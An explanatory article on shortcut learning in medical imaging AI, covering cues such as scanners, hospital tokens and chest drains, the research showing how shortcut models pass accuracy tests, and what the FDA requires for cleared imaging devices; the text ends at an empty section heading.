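# What cleared medical AI devices show about catching shortcut learning before deployment

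## What is shortcut learning, and what does it mean for a device to be cleared?

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a machine-learning model gets the right answers in its training data for the wrong reason. An imaging model learns from thousands of scans, each with a label such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, but it does not distinguish signs of the disease from other features of the image that correlate with the label. A shortcut is a cue the model relies on that predicts the label in the data but is not a sign of the disease.

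A hospital might X-ray its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine and everyone else with a fixed machine in the radiology department. Pneumonia is more common among the patients in bed, and the two machines produce slightly different images. The choice of machine is therefore a confounder, a factor linked to both the image and the diagnosis. Wards and treatments can also be confounders. For instance, chest drains are associated with collapsed lungs. A confounder becomes a shortcut only if the model relies on it, here by giving an image a higher score because it looks like it came from the portable machine. If a second hospital installed this model and used portable machines for everyone in its emergency department, including patients with only bruised ribs, false alarms would increase. This difference in practice is a site effect, meaning any difference in images, patients or practice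 between hospitals that changes a model's output or accuracy. Site effects also occur in models that have no shortcut.

Such differences are common in medical imaging. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) note that data vary with the institution, scanner, imaging protocol and patients, and they list reliance on shortcuts among the field's known failures. Developers can look for such failures with external validation, which means testing on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. Internal validation uses held-out patients from the same hospitals as the training data, so the scanners and hospital practices are the same. Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm independent external validation in 173 of the 705 studies they reviewed, or 24.5%. Those studies concern research on foundation models (large models that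 developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to a task), so the figure doesn't measure how often products on sale are externally validated.

### Measuring accuracy

Most diagnostic imaging software gives each scan a score and flags the scan if the score passes a threshold. Testers then compare the flags with a reference diagnosis, such as one made by a panel of radiologists. The table shows a hypothetical test on 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia.

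| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, also 90%. How far a doctor should trust a flag also depends on how common the disease is. In this test, half of the 180 flags are false alarms. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had pneumonia, the same software would flag 9 of them along with 99 healthy people, and fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

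Both numbers also depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. Suppose two patients with pneumonia score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The patient with pneumonia scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

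All of these measures compare an output with a label. None of them records what in the image produced the output.

### Three routes to the US market

A company generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell diagnostic imaging software in the United States, because the FDA regulates such software as a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes the rules. The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and most AI-enabled devices so far are in Class II. A device is authorised if the FDA lets a company sell it, by any of three routes.

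Nearly all imaging AI goes through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. The company has to show that its product is as safe and effective as a device already legally on the market, which FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* calls being "substantially equivalent". The older device is called the predicate, and a product that passes is called a cleared device. The two devices don't have to be identical. According to FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices*, the comparison covers intended use, design, performance, safety, labelling and other characteristics. Companies usually pick a recently cleared product as the predicate, though they may choose one that is no longer sold.

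The De Novo route is for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. When the FDA grants a request, it writes a new regulation for that type of device, as its *De Novo Classification Request* explains. For a Class II device, the regulation includes special controls, which are requirements specific to the type, including the testing it needs. The new product can then serve as a predicate, so a single De Novo decision may lead to a long series of 510(k) clearances.

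Premarket approval is for Class III devices and is the most demanding of the three routes. The company has to develop clinical evidence for the product itself, without relying on a predicate.

A 510(k) comparison sets one product beside another, so it can miss a shortcut that both share. If both were trained on data from hospitals with the same practices, they may rely on the same cue, and similar accuracy figures would not reveal it. Special controls, which vary by device type, can require more than a comparison.

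### Types of imaging device

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, define the main types of radiology software by what each gives the clinician. The table restates these definitions in plain words and adds a type the radiology rules don't cover, autonomous software that screens for eye disease.

| Type | What the software provides | What remains with the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Image processing | Enhanced images, outlines of organs, measurements | The whole interpretation |
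| Triage | An alert that an urgent scan is waiting, with no mark on the image | Reading the scan, which stays in the queue either way |
| Detection | Marks on parts of the image that may be abnormal | Deciding what each mark means |
| Diagnosis | An assessment of whether a lesion looks suspicious for cancer | The diagnosis and the treatment decision |
| Combined detection and diagnosis | The location and the nature of a fracture, lesion or other finding | A complete review of the scan |
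| Autonomous | A screening result without a clinician's reading of the image | Acting on the result |

The best-known autonomous product is LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) describes it as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system.

The type of device affects how easily its user can notice a shortcut. If a detection device puts its mark on a bed rail, the radiologist can see the mistake and discount it. A triage device may not mark a location, so an alert triggered by a shortcut looks the same as one triggered by a real bleed. After a false alert, the radiologist will find nothing wrong on the scan but can't tell what triggered the alert. An autonomous device may be used without anyone looking at the image.

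Harrison.ai, an Australian company, recently asked the FDA to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review where the manufacturer already had a related device on the market. In return, manufacturers would monitor their products after sale, publish information about them and train users. The FDA refused in a final order of September 2026, according to a report by 康 (2026) for the Taiwanese news service SunMedia, *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*. The order covers four types of software, including programs that help to find or diagnose cancerous lesions and programs that alert clinicians to urgent findings. The agency refused because neither the petition nor the public comments had shown that 510(k) review was unnecessary for safety and effectiveness. Review before sale therefore remains the main safeguard, and monitoring after sale is secondary.

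### The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised since 1995. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, or 76%. Of the full list, 1,553 devices (96%) were authorised through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Strictly, only those 21 are "FDA-approved", though articles about the list often use the term for every device on it.

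The number of cleared AI devices has grown fast, with little change in the shares by specialty and clearance route. Lenz (2025), in *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, found 1,247 devices in July 2025, 77% of them in radiology and 96% cleared through 510(k). A later analysis, summarised in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, counted 1,430 devices up to the end of 2025, with almost the same shares.

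These counts may be too low, because the FDA describes its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, as "not a comprehensive resource". The FDA finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of authorised devices, or by the device's classification, so a product whose summary never mentions AI can be missed. Some devices are also added late. IntuitionLabs compared versions and found that the list held 691 devices in October 2023, whereas the September 2026 version contains 807 with decision dates up to that same day in 2023, so the older list lacked about one device in seven.

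"Radiology" refers to the FDA panel that led the review. That panel also handles software that only outlines organs, takes measurements or helps an operator capture a better image, so fewer than 1,230 of the products check for disease. Other panels review some imaging software, such as software for eye screening.

The same FDA page has a second warning, which matters more for anyone studying shortcuts. Each entry links to what the agency can release about the device, typically a short public summary that leaves out most of what the company may have submitted. The company may have run tests that the summary does not mention.

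### Three grades of evidence for a shortcut

Clearance does not settle whether a device relies on a shortcut, and neither does a disappointing result at some later hospital. The evidence that bears on the question comes in three grades, from weakest to strongest:

1. Accuracy fell at a new site.
2. Errors go with a particular site, scanner or patient factor.
3. Changing or removing the cue changes the output.

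A fall in accuracy has many possible causes, and the invented pneumonia test can show several of them. Suppose 80 of its 100 patients with pneumonia had severe disease and 20 had mild disease. The software caught 76 of the severe cases (95%) and 14 of the mild ones (70%), which gives the 90% in the table. A second hospital also has 100 patients with pneumonia, but only 40 have severe disease. If the software detects each kind of case at the same rate as before, it catches 38 severe and 42 mild cases, and sensitivity drops to 80% solely because the case mix has changed.

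The threshold can cause similar problems. If the new hospital's scanners shift every score down slightly, fewer scans reach the threshold. Sensitivity falls and specificity rises, but the AUC doesn't change because the patients are still ranked in the same order. Poor image quality is another possible cause, since a blurred image can hide pneumonia from a radiologist as much as from the software.

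Differences in how hospitals label their cases can also change the measured sensitivity. The first hospital may have confirmed each diagnosis with a CT scan, while the second took its diagnoses from written reports. Suppose the second hospital had the same patients as in the table, but its reports wrongly recorded ten healthy people as having pneumonia. At its usual rate for healthy people, the software would flag one of those ten. Its measured sensitivity would then be 91 of 110, or 83%, even though it had made no new mistakes. A shortcut could produce a drop of the same size, so it's impossible to tell from the sensitivity alone which of these explanations is correct.

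Evidence that errors vary with a particular factor is more useful because it points to a possible shortcut. Subgroup analysis, which reports accuracy separately by type of patient, scanner, site or disease, might show false alarms in 25% of healthy patients on the portable machine and 5% on the fixed one. A shortcut based on the machine could produce this difference, but so could X-rays that are harder to read, since patients in bed often cannot sit up or hold their breath. Researchers can compare patients of similar severity to help tell the two explanations apart, but the groups may still differ in some way that nobody recorded.

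The third grade avoids this problem by intervening. A researcher could X-ray the same patient on both machines a few minutes apart, or edit one image to look as if it came from the other machine. If the lungs are the same and the score changes, the model is responding to the machine. The result is less convincing if the intervention changes anything else. A clumsy edit, for example, may also alter the lungs or produce an image unlike any a scanner makes.

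A model can also rely on a shortcut to different degrees. If removing the cue lowers a score from 0.62 to 0.60 and the threshold is 0.5, the device still flags the case, so the change harms no patient. To show that a shortcut caused the errors at a given hospital, a researcher needs to know how many of those errors disappear when the cue is removed.

Looking inside a model can't replace the intervention, because a model can contain information about a cue without using it. Researchers can train a small second model, known as a probe, to guess the scanner or the hospital from the first model's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, the first model encodes the cue, meaning that the information is present somewhere in its calculations. Suppose a model reduces each X-ray to two numbers: *a*, which tracks cloudiness in the lungs, and *b*, which tracks the look of the machine. If its final score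 is 3*a* + 0*b*, a probe could identify the machine from *b* every time, yet *b* would have no effect on the score. If the score were 3*a* + 2*b*, the probe would do equally well, but the model would be using the machine as a cue. Changing *b* while holding *a* fixed distinguishes the two cases, because the score changes only in the second.

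## How can a model that uses a shortcut pass an accuracy test?

An accuracy test compares a model's outputs with labels, so a model can score well by using any cue that predicts the labels in the test set. Internal validation uses data from the training hospitals, where the same scanners, wards and treatment habits still link the cue to the disease. A shortcut then works as well on the test patients as it did in training. Researchers have demonstrated this on models they built or downloaded for study. None of the models below was an authorised device, so the experiments show how a model that uses a shortcut can pass a test, but they don't show how common such models are among products on sale.

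### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They used 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. The neural networks were research models based on a published design, not authorised products. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

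The table gives the AUC for each choice of training data, always on patients who were not in the training set.

| Training data | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test but 0.815 in Indiana. Even without the Indiana result, the pooled figure is odd, because the same model scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, about the same as the models trained on one hospital. The pooled AUC can exceed both values because it also counts pairs of patients from different hospitals. Given the pneumonia rates, roughly three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test match a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't. A model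 can rank nearly all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. When Zech and colleagues ignored the images and ranked every X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.861.

A separate network, trained only to identify the hospital system, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%). One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right. COVID-19 models may have used such tokens too, according to work by DeGrave and colleagues cited in *Drop the shortcuts*. But the network didn't need the token. When Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into 49 regions, the network could identify NIH with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions alone, on average, so cropping out the corners would leave many other clues.

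A network can encode a cue without relying on it, so none of this proves that the pneumonia model used the hospital as a cue. To test whether it did, the researchers trained the model on different sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on held-out patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 at the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. A stronger link between hospital and disease raised the model's score at the two hospitals and lowered it in Indiana.

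This is much better evidence than the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which could also reflect differences in patients or labels. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray was labeled positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The size of the loss in Indiana is uncertain because only 39 images there showed pneumonia (0.641, 95% confidence interval 0.552 to 0.730).

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, have since found the same dependence on the training data. They trained research models to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder, and also tested retinal scans with an artificial confounder. How heavily the models relied on the shortcut depended on how strongly the confounder and the disease were correlated in the training data. Rebalancing the data reduced this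 reliance, and the best results came from combining rebalancing with training that separated the features of the disease from those of the confounder.

### Recognising the laboratory

Larger training sets may not solve the problem, even though a model that has seen images from many hospitals should be less likely to depend on the look of one. Pathology offers a test because its foundation models learn from millions of microscope images of tissue. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves a visible signature on each slide.

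*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) introduces PathoROB, a benchmark made from images of 28 biological classes, such as tumour and normal tissue, collected at 34 medical centres. The paper tests 20 foundation models as research models, not as authorised devices. A foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and images with similar features count as neighbours. PathoROB's main score, the robustness index, measures how far an image's neighbours share its biological class rather than its medical centre. All 20 models fell short of full robustness, some by much more than others. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind much of the work, an image's hospital of origin could be predicted from its features with 88–98% accuracy.

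Kömen and colleagues give the training method as one reason scale hasn't removed the signature. Foundation models learn without diagnostic labels, by capturing whatever distinguishes one image from another, and staining distinguishes images very well. Whether a diagnostic tool then relies on the signature depends on the data used to build it. In one of their experiments, most of the normal tissue in a classifier's training data came from one hospital. The classifier learned to treat that hospital's signature as a sign of normal tissue, and it confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal.

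An earlier study of ten such models, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), traced errors in classifying cancer type to the same source. The misleading neighbours were images of other cancer types from the same centre. Kömen and colleagues found that correcting the colours of the slides or adjusting the features afterwards reduces such errors but does not eliminate them.

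Better foundation models have reduced the shortcut problem without removing it. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance* tested seven models on soft tissue tumours in controlled experiments that varied the stain and the scanner. Several models held up fairly well, especially after training on a few slides with varied stains. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) scored individual images and found that even in models where biology dominated on the typical image, the confounder dominated on some images, which an average can hide.

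### Hip fractures in one hospital system

Training and testing within one hospital system may not avoid site effects, because patients there are still imaged on different machines for reasons connected with their illness. In the pneumonia study, a network could tell Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in the test set. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%. Zech and colleagues discovered only later, when they looked at the images, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one stored its images with black and white reversed.

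Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) examined how much such differences can contribute to a diagnosis in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. Using 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai system, they built a research model, again not an authorised product, that detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The same kind of model could identify the scanner almost perfectly (AUC 1.00) and could often tell whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79). Without any X-rays, hospital records such as the scanner, department and order priority predicted fractures better than the image model did (AUC 0.89).

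The researchers then matched each fracture X-ray in the test set to one without a fracture, from a patient who was similar in specified ways. If both X-rays in each pair come from the same scanner, knowing the scanner no longer helps a model identify the one with the fracture. A model that can detect the break in the bone should still rank the two correctly.

The AUC was 0.77 with randomly chosen counterparts and 0.76 with counterparts matched on age and sex. It fell to 0.67 when the researchers also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls. When they added hospital factors to the matching, it fell to 0.52 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), which is no better than guessing. Matching only on age and sex, a common precaution, would not have revealed the problem.

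Not every fracture model behaves this way. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same check on a research model from Adelaide, by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC was 0.99 before and after matching. The check was less thorough because the Adelaide records had fewer factors to match on, but a score that high leaves little room for a hidden dependence on the factors it did cover. Gale's team had trained on many more fractures, cropped each image to the hip joint and kept far more detail. The Mount Sinai model learned from only 572 X-rays with fractures, shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels. It probably relied on the circumstances of the scan because fractures were hard to learn from those images. Its result shows that a model can reach a respectable AUC with almost no ability to detect the disease, but a carefully built model can avoid this.

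The circumstances of a scan can help predict a fracture. A patient whose doctor ordered an urgent X-ray after a fall is more likely to have one, and Badgeley and colleagues accept that a fully autonomous system could benefit from such information. But a radiologist who uses the software already knows about the fall, and if the score also reflects it, the radiologist unknowingly counts the same evidence twice. In a simulation, combining the image model's output with patient data as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. That loss was small, but it could be much larger if the hospital replaced its scanners or changed how it sorted patients, because the old associations would no longer hold.

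### Recognising race, sex and age

Cues can also come from the patients themselves. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained research models, none of them authorised products, to predict patients' self-reported race from images, which radiologists generally cannot do. The models achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from datasets not used in training, and 0.81 on mammograms.

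The researchers tried to explain how race could be predicted from the images, but couldn't. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. In most cases, one ninth of a chest X-ray worked almost as well as the whole image, so the cue can't simply be cropped out.

This ability may not extend to every type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a similar attempt with ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex well at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate, generalized poorly and seemed to depend on confounders. Ultrasound videos and X-rays are too different for this finding to overturn the X-ray result, but it counts against assuming that race is visible in medical images generally.

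Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to predict race, but a diagnostic model might encode race and not use it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, came closer to testing whether a model uses what it encodes. They trained 3,456 research models, none of them an authorised product, on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the task and training method. They used probes to measure how well each disease model's features predicted a patient's age, race or sex, then compared the result with the model's fairness gap, here the difference between two groups in how often the model missed disease.

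Models that encoded a characteristic more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the task of deciding whether an X-ray was free of disease, and 0.59 for sex in the pneumothorax task. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models used demographic shortcuts. These correlations across models fit that conclusion, but a training setting that strengthens the encoding of age could also widen the gap in some other way.

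Several training methods nearly closed the gaps on held-out patients from Boston, but the results at other hospitals matter more for testing. A model's overall AUC in Boston was a good guide to its AUC on outside datasets, but the same was not true of its fairness. In five of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. A buyer who saw only the overall AUC from a new hospital could not detect this. The fairest models on outside data were often those that encoded the least demographic information.

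Later work supports this. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that, across five public datasets, a newer research model missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients, and that these gaps were larger than those of radiologists. *Drop the shortcuts* found that randomly altering the training images made race harder to detect and improved fairness.

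### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. A drain on an X-ray is therefore a sign that somebody has already diagnosed the pneumothorax.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a research model, not an authorised product, trained on the NIH X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, which is used to treat the condition. The team then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set for the presence of a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for the 80% of cases with a drain and 0.77 for the rest.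 The overall AUC therefore mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warned that a regulator could approve such a model on its overall result.

The gap alone doesn't prove that the model relied on drains, because doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, and a small one is harder to see. In the same paper, the Adelaide hip fracture model, which had kept its AUC under matching, also did worse on harder cases, catching 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of subtle ones. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare pneumothorax cases of similar size or remove the drain from the image. Still, a gap of 0.17 is large, and the hazard to untreated patients is the same either way.

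The drain has since become a standard example of a shortcut. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) cites later studies in which models detected untreated pneumothorax less accurately and used heart monitor cables as a cue for another kind of lung collapse. The paper's method fine-tunes one model on a small, carefully balanced set of images and uses it to guide a second model, which learns from a large dataset that contains the shortcut. In many of the experiments, the second model did about as well as one trained on data without the shortcut.

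### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 500 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 500 without. A drain appears on 80% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax and on 5% of those without, since some of the other patients may have had a drain to remove fluid. An imaginary model flags every X-ray that shows a drain. When there is no drain, it uses signs of the pneumothorax itself, and flags 60% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax and 5% of those without.

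| | X-rays | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Healthy, drain | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| Healthy, no drain | 475 | 24 | 5% |

The model flags 460 of the 500 diseased X-rays, so its sensitivity is 92%. It flags 49 of the 500 healthy ones, so its specificity is about 90%. Both figures look good, but a triage device for pneumothorax is meant to find untreated patients, and the model misses 40 of 100 of them. A model that caught 92% of cases both with and without a drain would have the same overall sensitivity but miss only eight of those 100.

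A model that detected only drains and could not recognise a pneumothorax would still have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% on this test.

The first model now goes to a second hospital, which supplied no training data, for a test on 300 patients with a pneumothorax and 2,700 without. Doctors there insert drains as often as at the first hospital. Of the 300 diseased X-rays, 240 show a drain, and the model flags them all. It also flags 36 of the other 60, so its sensitivity is again 92% (276 of 300). Of the 2,700 healthy X-rays, it flags 135 with drains and about 128 without, so its specificity is again about 90%. The device has passed external validation, and its accuracy appears stable across hospitals with very different rates of disease.

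Testing at more hospitals with the same habits would give a more precise estimate of the same sensitivity. The sensitivity depends on the share of diseased patients who have a drain. If that share is *d*, the sensitivity is 0.6 + 0.4*d*. At *d* = 0.5 it is 80%, and among patients X-rayed on arrival in an emergency department, where *d* is close to zero, it is about 60%. A hospital that takes more of its X-rays after treatment would make the device look better, with a sensitivity of 96% at *d* = 0.9.

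Reporting results separately for patients without a drain would reveal the problem in either hospital. But this requires knowing which X-rays show a drain, and hospital databases may not record that. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that dividing patients by recorded attributes cannot find a weakness tied to something nobody recorded. Oakden-Rayner's team needed a radiologist to label the drains by eye.

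### Which shortcuts a new hospital exposes

External validation can expose a shortcut only if the link between the cue and the disease doesn't hold at the new hospital. Some links are local, but others result from medical practices that are common almost everywhere.

| Cue | Why it predicts disease in the training data | At a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, lettering, stain or image processing | One training site has more disease than another | Usually exposed, because the marks differ or appear on every image |
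| Scanner | Sicker patients go to a particular machine | Exposed if the new hospital has other machines or assigns them differently |
| A hospital's disease rate | The training data pool hospitals with different rates | Exposed, because one new hospital has no such contrast to exploit |
| Chest drain | Treatment follows diagnosis | Hidden if treatment practice is the same |
| Portable X-ray machine | Staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed | Hidden if the new hospital does likewise |
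| Age, sex or race | Disease or diagnosis is more common in one group | Depends on whether the new hospital has the same pattern |

A local shortcut does not always lower the AUC. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the score of any image that looks as if it came from Mount Sinai, and every image at the new hospital looks that way. False alarms will rise sharply at the manufacturer's threshold, but the AUC will stay the same, as it does after any uniform shift in scores.

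Small tests can also miss a real drop in performance. Zech and colleagues compared internal and external results five times and found a clear drop in three. The other two comparisons were both in Indiana, where there were only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the margins of error were wide. The pooled model's local shortcut, however, was detectable without testing at a new hospital, because the model's AUC within each training hospital was far below its AUC on the pooled data.

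To catch a model that relies on cues such as drains and portable machines, a test has to change the kind of patient rather than add hospitals. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that models using confounders of this kind might generalise well and still have little clinical value. A pneumothorax triage device has to be tested on X-rays taken before treatment, which could come from the hospital that supplied the training data.

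## What evidence does the FDA require before an imaging AI is sold?

The FDA's regulation for triage software requires a company's test set to include enough cases from "important cohorts" to estimate the device's accuracy in each, such as subsets defined by "clinically relevant confounders". The company and the FDA's reviewers have to work out which confounders those are. This could lead them to test pneumothorax software on patients without a chest drain, though no FDA regulation specifically requires that test.

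Special controls like this one are legally binding. The FDA's guidance documents contain much more detail about test data, but they are only recommendations.

### Special controls by type of device

The table summarises the testing rules in force in August 2026. The radiology rules come from the eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* (2026), and the rules for eye devices come from a separate part of the eCFR.

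| Type and regulation | What the company has to show | Must the test set cover confounders? |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (892.2080) | Standalone accuracy, and effective triage, for example a shorter wait before a clinician looks at an urgent scan | Yes |
| Diagnosis of suspicious lesions (892.2060) | Standalone accuracy, and better performance by clinicians who use the device | Yes |
| Detection (892.2070) | Better performance by clinicians who use the device, through standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study "as applicable" | Yes |
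| Combined detection and diagnosis (892.2090) | Standalone accuracy, including the location of findings, and better performance by the kind of clinician who will use the device | Yes |
| Autonomous retinal screening (886.1100) | Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under the expected conditions of use | No, but the company has to measure variation due to the user and the camera |

The four radiology regulations share almost the same wording on confounders. They also require the company to summarise its results by confounder in the device's labelling, and give lesion and organ characteristics, disease stages and imaging equipment as examples. The June 2025 rule for combined devices has a slightly different list that includes patient demographics and medical history. Neither list mentions treatment, although "medical history" could cover it. Most of the examples are reasons why a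 case might be harder to read, and imaging equipment is the one most likely to become a shortcut.

None of the four regulations explicitly requires the test data to be separate from the training data, but a newer regulation, 892.2055, requires an independent test set. It applies to a device type that the FDA created in June 2026 for machine-learning software that takes measurements from scans and has a change control plan, which is an agreement with the FDA on future updates. The regulation also requires a detailed description of the training data, including subsets defined by confounders. A reviewer who could see from this description that nearly all the diseased patients had been scanned on one machine would know to look for a shortcut before seeing any accuracy figures.

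The rule for ordinary image-processing software, 892.2050, is the weakest. Its special controls are voluntary technical standards for image files and displays, and none of them cover accuracy. Any accuracy testing has to come from the 510(k) comparison with the predicate device.

The retinal regulation grew out of one product, IDx-DR. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* (2018) limits the software to adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy. The company's clinical data must support that use, so they must come from undiagnosed people, who should have few signs of treatment that a model could use as a shortcut. A similar restriction on a pneumothorax triage device would rule out a test set in which many patients already have chest drains.

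### Standalone tests, reader studies and prospective studies

A standalone test can be enough to establish the accuracy of triage software, because a radiologist will read the scan whether or not the software flags it. The company must also show that triage is effective, but the regulation doesn't require a reader study.

The time saved by triage depends on the hospital as well as the software. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method FDA scientists developed to calculate it using queueing theory, with inputs such as how common the disease is, how fast patients arrive and how many radiologists are on duty. The average time saved can improve even when a device relies on a shortcut. If it flags patients who already have a chest drain, their scans move up the queue and the average improves, but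 untreated patients may wait as long as before.

Software whose output a clinician has to interpret generally needs a reader study. In the usual design, as described by Petrick and colleagues at the FDA, clinicians interpret a set of cases with and without the software, and the analysis allows for variation among both readers and patients. Most of these studies use stored images under laboratory conditions. The readers often see only the image, although in a hospital they would also have the patient's history and other test results.

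The detection rule is more flexible, as the words "as applicable" suggest. Petrick and colleagues note that standalone results are a benchmark for comparing devices, which can reduce the need for clinical testing in later submissions. A company whose product closely resembles its predicate may therefore not need a new reader study.

A reader study is an unreliable way to find a shortcut. Radiologists can see a chest drain for themselves, so a device that responds mainly to drains should help them little with untreated patients, and a study with enough of those patients could reveal this. But radiologists can't see the faint traces a scanner leaves in an image. If the scanner predicts disease in the test set as it did in the training data, readers who follow the software will be right more often, and the shortcut will count as a benefit of the device.

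The five regulations in the table don't use the word "prospective", which describes a study that recruits patients and then collects their images. The FDA has nevertheless seen such studies in submissions for software that helps doctors find abnormal tissue during a colonoscopy. Petrick and colleagues give this software as an example of when a prospective study may be necessary, with one group of patients examined using the software and another without it. Stored video is a poor substitute because the doctor steers the camera while the software is running. Retinal screening comes close to needing a prospective study too, since a company can hardly use an archive of good photographs to measure how new users and their cameras affect the results.

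### Accuracy goals for triage devices

The triage regulation sets no minimum accuracy. Companies choose a goal before the test. A common goal is for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Reviewers and companies have settled on this unwritten standard through practice.

A model that uses a shortcut can easily meet this requirement. The imaginary pneumothorax model in the previous section flagged 460 of 500 diseased X-rays, a sensitivity of 92% (confidence interval about 89% to 94%), and had a specificity of about 90%. It would pass, even though it caught only 60 of the 100 diseased patients without a drain.

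Applying the same goal to those 100 patients would expose the problem, since the interval for 60 of 100 runs from about 50% to 69%. If the test set had only ten untreated patients and the device flagged six of them, the interval would run from about 31% to 83%. The company could report that result truthfully, and no one could conclude from it that the device fell short of 80%. The requirement for "sufficient numbers" of cases is therefore as important as the requirement to consider confounders.

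### What FDA reviewers look for in the test data

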